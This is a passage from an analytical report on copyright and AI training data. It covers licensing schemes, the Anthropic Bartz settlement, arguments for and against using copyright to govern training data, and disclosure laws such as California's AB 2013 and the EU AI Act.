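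The HarperCollins price gave smaller sellers a reference point. Tech Policy Press' *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data Is Eroding Big Tech's* describes Created by Humans, an agency that signs up authors and offers their books to developers individually or in batches. Another firm, Calliope Networks, has drawn up a "license to scrape" for YouTube creators.

Under a voluntary collective licence, many owners authorise one body to license all their works together. A developer pays the body, which divides the money among its members. The International Center for Law & Economics compares this to the societies that collect royalties when radio stations and bars play music. One such society, Sweden's STIM, launched a licence for AI music companies in September 2025, charging a mix of fees and a share of revenue. Its German counterpart, GEMA, has proposed charging 30% of a provider's net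 income from generating music. Neither can license songs outside its repertoire, so a developer that has trained on everything it could find can still be sued by other owners.

Extended collective licensing closes that gap by law. The government authorises a body that already represents many owners in a field, and the body's licences then cover non-members too. Non-members can claim a share of the money or opt out. Nordic countries have used such schemes for decades, and Norway's national library relies on one to put copyrighted books online. Spain proposed a version for AI training in November 2024 but withdrew it two months later after artists objected.

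The United States would probably need new legislation. In 2011 a federal judge rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell out-of-print books unless the copyright owners opted out, partly because he thought Congress should decide the matter.

Under a compulsory licence, a developer gives notice and pays a set rate, and the owner cannot refuse. American law already works this way for cover versions of songs. Once a songwriter has released a song, anyone may record it and pay a rate set by a panel of royalty judges, about 13 cents a copy in 2026. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed something similar for AI. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not opt out. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed body.

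A compulsory licence is the only one of the four that would have guaranteed Ross access to the headnotes. Collective schemes would not have helped if Thomson Reuters had stayed out of them. But lawmakers might well exclude direct competitors from a compulsory licence, since otherwise a company could have to license its material to a rival trying to replace it.

### What did Anthropic's $1.5 billion pay for?

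Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills. The settlement covers 482,460 books:

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,109 per book

Lawyers' fees come out of that sum, and many authors share the rest with their publishers.

Before the settlement, Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them. Only Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate libraries remained for trial. Authors can therefore claim a payment if their books were in the pirated files, whether or not Anthropic trained a model on them, but get nothing for books that Anthropic only bought and scanned. These terms don't fit Mills's description of the settlement as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.

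The price also reflects what Anthropic risked at trial. US law lets the owner of a registered work claim damages without proving any loss, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 books in the settlement, that meant between about $362 million and $72 billion. The settlement was roughly four times the minimum. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the settlement left out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered them in time. The payment would be about $214 a copy if it were spread over all seven million.

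Anthropic also did not get what a licensee pays for, because it had to destroy the pirated files and the settlement gives it no permission for future training. HarperCollins's $5,000 is better evidence of what a training licence costs, because it buys three years' permission to use a book. But it is only one publisher's price, for books the buyer chose.

### Can licensing work for the whole internet?

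Sag argues that developers cannot license enough data to train the most advanced language models. They can make deals with owners of large collections, but most of the text on the web belongs to people who have never licensed anything. A developer would have to find each of them, agree on terms and check that they own what they are selling. In Sag's account, doing this for an ordinary web page would cost far more than any plausible licence fee.

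Even books can be difficult to license. According to the *Kadrey* ruling, Meta's staff discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that publishers often did not hold the right to license books for AI training because the authors had kept it. Meta gave up on licensing and turned to pirate libraries.

Stratton (2025) makes the publishers' case in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, arguing that developers put speed to market ahead of copyright compliance and now claim that licensing all the works they need is impossible. The publishers' strongest answer is that if a licensing market works for books or news, developers should pay for those works even if they cannot license the whole web. A developer that cannot find the owner of an old forum post can still find a publisher such as HarperCollins. This fits *Texaco*, where the judges asked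 whether there was a workable way to pay for the journal articles in dispute, not for everything Texaco might want to copy.

I find this persuasive as an answer on feasibility, but it does not meet the circularity objection.

 That publishers can sell a licence does not settle whether a developer needs one.

Collective licensing schemes reduce the cost of negotiating, but they still have to find the people they owe. When streaming services in the United States moved to a new blanket licence for songs in 2021, they handed over about $424 million in past royalties that they had not matched to an owner. Most web pages lack the registries and professional publishers that songs have, so a collecting body for web text would probably be unable to pay out a larger share of the royalties it collected.

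Payments to individuals would also be small. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens.

- At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, a token costs about 4 cents, and 15 trillion tokens would cost about $580 billion.
- If a developer instead set aside $1 billion and divided it by length, the novel would earn about $9.

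Dividing the money by length undervalues novels, since a developer would probably pay more for a page of edited prose than for a page of forum posts. But no way of dividing it would give most authors a living. Tech Policy Press' *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives* raises another objection, that licensing may do little to protect creative jobs. A record label that already owns the rights to thousands of recordings can train a music generator on them and hire fewer musicians.

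Licensing may do more to keep new material coming. Fagan (2026) describes how AI summaries reduce visits to the websites they draw on, and asks when the resulting loss of content would start to harm the models. A news site that loses its readers may stop publishing, so a developer has a self-interested reason to pay for future articles that doesn't apply to a novel published in 1995.

The last objection is that licensing favours the richest developers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI and Content* (2025) answers that licensors have long charged universities less than companies, and could charge small developers less than large ones. That would lower the fee, but a start-up would still have to negotiate with each owner, and any owner could refuse. Collective licences on published terms would help small developers more.

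Sag (2026), in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, suggests that a licensing industry could develop around what AI models produce, following the example of YouTube's Content ID. Content ID compares uploaded videos with a library of protected works and lets an owner block a match or take the advertising revenue. An AI company that filtered its outputs similarly would know which work it had matched and whom to pay. Such a system could pay the owner of a cartoon character whenever a user generates a picture of it, but it would pay nothing to a novelist whose book had only helped a model learn to write.

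## How far can copyright law govern the data behind AI models?

Fair use and licensing determine who may copy a work and who gets paid. Some critics of the AI industry also want copyright to limit, more generally, what data companies use to train their models. It can only partly do this, because it gives owners strong rights over wording and images but gives none to other people with a reason to object, such as a patient whose medical file has leaked.

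### The case for copyright

Copyright's main advantage is that it already applies. A work has copyright as soon as someone writes it down or records it, so most recent articles, photographs and forum posts in a training set have a copyright owner. The owner of an American work must register it before suing, but does not have to wait for a new law or persuade a regulator to act. The *New York Times*, for example, did not need the Justice Department's approval to sue OpenAI. Dorrell, in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, counts more than 50 US infringement cases against technology firms.

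Lawsuits also reveal facts that companies keep private. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's use of pirate libraries, and about Meta's decision to give up on licences, comes from court records. But disclosure can be limited to the lawyers in the case. When authors sued OpenAI, their lawyers had to inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

Courts can order payment and, under section 503 of the Copyright Act, the destruction of infringing copies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, notes that the photo agency Getty Images asked a court to order the "destruction" of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A court might well refuse, but a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model cannot ignore the risk. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy pirated files but not its models.

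Several scholars see copyright as the most powerful law available. Craig (2025) opposes this view in *The AI-Copyright Trap* but quotes its supporters at length. Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun write that many artists and activists consider copyright "one of the few tools left to demand accountability" from technology companies. Amanda Levendowski calls it "a really robust hammer". She suggests that courts deciding fair use should weigh a technology's public harms as well as its benefits.

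Levendowski's proposal would let a judge count harms such as deepfakes against an AI company. But a novelist's lawsuit is an odd place to deal with deepfakes, because the people in the fake videos would not be in court and any damages would go to the novelist.

### The case against

Carys Craig, a law professor at York University in Toronto, argues that copyright is "neither apposite nor equipped" to govern how companies develop AI. In Craig's view, training turns a work into statistics and does not use it as expression, because a machine is not an audience and takes in no message. The US Copyright Office rejects that account of training, but Craig's policy argument does not depend on it.

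That argument starts from what Craig calls the "if value, then right" fallacy. A company may profit from a work without owing its author anything, just as a novelist may profit from what they learn by reading other novels. If the law gave owners a right to payment for training, Craig expects that publishers, record labels and collecting bodies would take most of the money, since authors usually sign their rights away. When a newspaper licenses its archive, a freelance journalist whose articles are in it gets only what their contract provides. Craig cites the writer Cory Doctorow's observation that unions have done more for creative workers' incomes than longer or broader copyrights have.

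Craig also describes how fast the debate has moved in Canada. In 2019 a parliamentary committee recommended allowing people to copy works for "informational analysis", and very few witnesses objected. By the end of 2023 the government was asking the public how much developers should pay for such copying, not whether they should pay. This change is easier to defend than Craig allows, because in 2019 the typical system analysed text and few authors had reason to fear that it would write books.

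The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)'s *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) compares AI training with the copying search engines do to index the web, which courts have accepted as fair use. It calls copyright "the wrong tool" for dealing with lost jobs. In an earlier article, EFF argued for stronger privacy, labour and antitrust laws, which would also protect people against later technologies unrelated to generative AI.

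This is good advice for a legislature but less useful to an illustrator with a complaint today. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and it has no universal basic income, which is one of Craig's alternatives. People turn to copyright partly because those other protections don't exist yet.

The objection about competition is harder to answer, because copyright lets an owner choose who may use a work. EFF points to Thomson Reuters, which refused Ross a licence and then sued it, and to Getty, which launched its own image generator shortly after suing the maker of Stable Diffusion. Both companies trained AI themselves, so neither objected to the practice itself. Owners therefore tend to refuse permission when it suits their business interests, and there is no reason to expect them to stop the most dangerous or careless uses. An essay in Lawfare adds that stronger copyright is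 a poor way to curb large technology companies, because the biggest copyright owners are very large companies too.

The legal-technology firms that supported Ross on appeal feared for their own products. Their lawyers, Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein (2025), warned in *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* that a ruling against Ross could let "a single publisher" control how people search the law. Many such firms are small and could not afford to defend against even a weak lawsuit. According to the brief, law librarians raised the same concern years earlier, when West claimed copyright in the page numbering of its volumes.

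The Third Circuit's decision gives Thomson Reuters less control than the brief warned it would. As Bibas noted, a rival can pay lawyers to write its own questions. But that costs money, and a start-up may struggle to prove that thousands of short legal summaries were written independently of Westlaw's.

### What copyright controls in four documents

Suppose a company is training a model to help lawyers with medical negligence cases. The training data include a Westlaw headnote, the judicial opinion it summarises, a novel the company bought in a shop, and a medical record that someone stole from a hospital and posted online.

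| Document | Who owns the copyright | What the owner can control |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw headnote | Thomson Reuters | Copying of the editors' wording, at least to build a rival research product |
| Judicial opinion | Nobody | Nothing |
| Purchased novel | The author or publisher | Outputs that repeat its text, and possibly training |
| Leaked medical record | Usually the doctor or hospital, for notes and photographs | Copying of the notes and photographs, but not of the medical facts |

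Thomson Reuters owns the wording of its headnotes but not the rules of law they state, so anyone may read an opinion, summarise the same point in their own words and train a model on that summary.

Judicial opinions are free of copyright because the Supreme Court has held that judges cannot own what they write as part of their duties. Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein quote the Court's conclusion that "no one can own the law". Nobody can therefore use copyright to keep an opinion out of a training set, even an opinion that a higher court has since overturned or that describes a witness's illness in detail.

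The novelist is in a stronger position, though perhaps not as strong as most readers would guess. Under the *Bartz* ruling, the company could train on the book without permission. Other courts may disagree, especially if they accept the theory of market dilution. Copyright does not cover the novel's ideas, historical facts or general style. If the company had bought an e-book instead, the seller's terms might forbid training under contract law.

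Medical records show most clearly the mismatch between who holds copyright and whom the data describes. A blood pressure reading and a diagnosis are facts, so nobody owns copyright in them. Copyright probably covers the doctor's written notes, but it belongs to the doctor or the employer. The patient has no copyright claim because they wrote none of the record. Craig points out that the same rule protects a comic strip and a photograph of a patient's wound, because someone made each of them.

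In 2022 an artist who uses the name Lapine found photographs of her face in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images. Her doctor had taken them for her medical file. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so any copyright claim would have been the doctor's. A hospital that owned the copyright in leaked patient photographs could sue the AI company, but it might not want to publicise its own leak. It could even sell the company a licence, which would resolve the copyright problem but not the patient's complaint.

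Privacy law fits the complaint better, though in the United States it has gaps too. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a developer that finds a record online, and patients cannot sue under it. EU data protection law restricts how almost any organisation uses health data and gives people a right to have data erased. Laws other than copyright can also lead to the destruction of a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures.

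Copyright protection also doesn't depend on whether content is harmful or accurate. A US Army manual on explosives has no copyright because federal employees wrote it, so a developer can train on it without permission. The owner of an extremist website can license its contents like any other publisher, and a false medical article has the same protection as a true one. Requiring permission could improve a dataset if developers bought edited books instead of using forum posts. But Craig expects that developers would rely on incomplete data drawn mostly from culturally dominant sources, which would make bias worse. The outcome would depend on which owners agreed to sell.

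Copyright law also does little to establish the provenance of training data, meaning where it came from and how the developer obtained it. The law does not require companies to keep or publish records of their training data, and the risk of a lawsuit may even encourage them to reveal less. Several legislatures have therefore turned to disclosure requirements.

### Disclosure laws and bills

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru compares an undocumented training set to a restaurant meal whose cook cannot say what is in it. Discussing this comparison, Craig accepts that there may be good reasons to make developers disclose their data, but notes that food labels protect the diner, not the farmer who grew the wheat. Similarly, some AI disclosure rules give the public a general description of the data, while others mainly help copyright owners decide whether to sue.

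| Law or bill | What developers must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Publish a summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system | In force since January 2026 |
| EU opt-out from text and data mining | Leave out works whose owners have reserved their rights, unless they have permission | In force under a 2019 directive |
| EU AI Act | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | In force for new general-purpose models since August 2025; older ones have until August 2027 |
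| TRAIN Act | Answer subpoenas from owners who suspect a company trained on their work | Bill in Congress |
| CLEAR Act | Notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works used in training | Bill in Congress |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Get consent before using personal data or copyrighted works | Bill in Congress |

AB 2013 covers more than copyright. A developer must state where its datasets came from, roughly how large they are, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information. These disclosures could alert a patient that a dataset includes health data, but the law does not require a list of individual works or people. It sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement probably depends on California's general law against unfair business practices. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that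 the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend it.

In the EU, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer, unless the owner opts out. Owners of online works must opt out in a form that software can read, such as a file telling web crawlers not to access the site. Research organisations and cultural institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, from which owners cannot opt out.

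A newspaper that runs its own website can easily opt out. Opting out works less well for a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's sites, and it doesn't affect models that developers have already trained. EFF also objects to opt-out signals because it sees owners' efforts to shape web standards and state AI laws as attempts to control fair uses.

The AI Act builds on the opt-out by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting it. They must also publish a summary of their training content on an official template, in which large companies list the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken. A photographer may learn from the summary that a company scraped a site with her pictures on it, but not whether it took any particular picture. Ross's search tool would probably have fallen outside both AB 2013, which covers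 only generative AI, and these AI Act duties, which cover only general-purpose models.

The American bills would give copyright owners more detail. Under the TRAIN Act, an owner who believed in good faith that a company had trained on their work could obtain a subpoena for its records. If the company refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work, though the company could still argue fair use. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), a group that favours strong intellectual property rights, welcomed the CLEAR Act when Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced it in February. That bill would put the information in a public database, which owners could check before going to court. Only the third bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would offer much to the patient, because it would let people sue over personal data as well as copyrighted works.

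None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven had reached the House floor. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described another Senate measure that month that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) suggests the next Congress might be the first to take up AI copyright law comprehensively.

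### Can the EU reach training done elsewhere?

A country's copyright law generally covers only copying within its borders. A company can therefore train a model where the law is lenient and sell it elsewhere. Japan, for instance, allows copying for data analysis unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

In London, Getty dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its argument that the model itself was an infringing copy. But the same month a Munich court held, in a suit by the music collecting society GEMA, that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them. If other courts follow Munich, copyright owners could sue over a model's contents no matter where the company trained it, but only for works they can show it has memorised.

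The AI Act makes copyright compliance a condition of selling in Europe. Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should meet the copyright duty wherever the model was trained. This is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage through lower copyright standards abroad. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the Department's claim that paying for training data would handicap American firms. A company could win on fair use in New York and still breach the AI Act by ignoring European opt-outs.

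The legal basis for this is open to challenge. A recital helps courts interpret an act but cannot create a duty on its own. The binding article requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a provider could argue that this law does not cover copying on a server in Virginia. The European Commission can reply that the article expressly mentions opt-outs, which would mean little if a company could avoid them by training abroad. The Commission's reading seems closer to what legislators wanted, but the EU's Court of Justice might give more weight to the territorial limits of copyright.

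Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the market. Compliance will be hard to check because, under another recital, the EU's AI Office is not supposed to examine training data work by work. Officials will mostly have to rely on the company's own policy and summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code that commits them to respect opt-outs and avoid pirate sites when crawling the web. Meta refused to sign.

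An author cannot use Recital 106 to claim damages for copying that took place in the United States. The author can complain to the Commission, which decides whether to act. This route lacks the main advantage of copyright, which is that owners can enforce it themselves. The Commission also has leverage only over companies that want European customers, so a developer that keeps its model off the EU market can ignore the opt-outs when it trains abroad.
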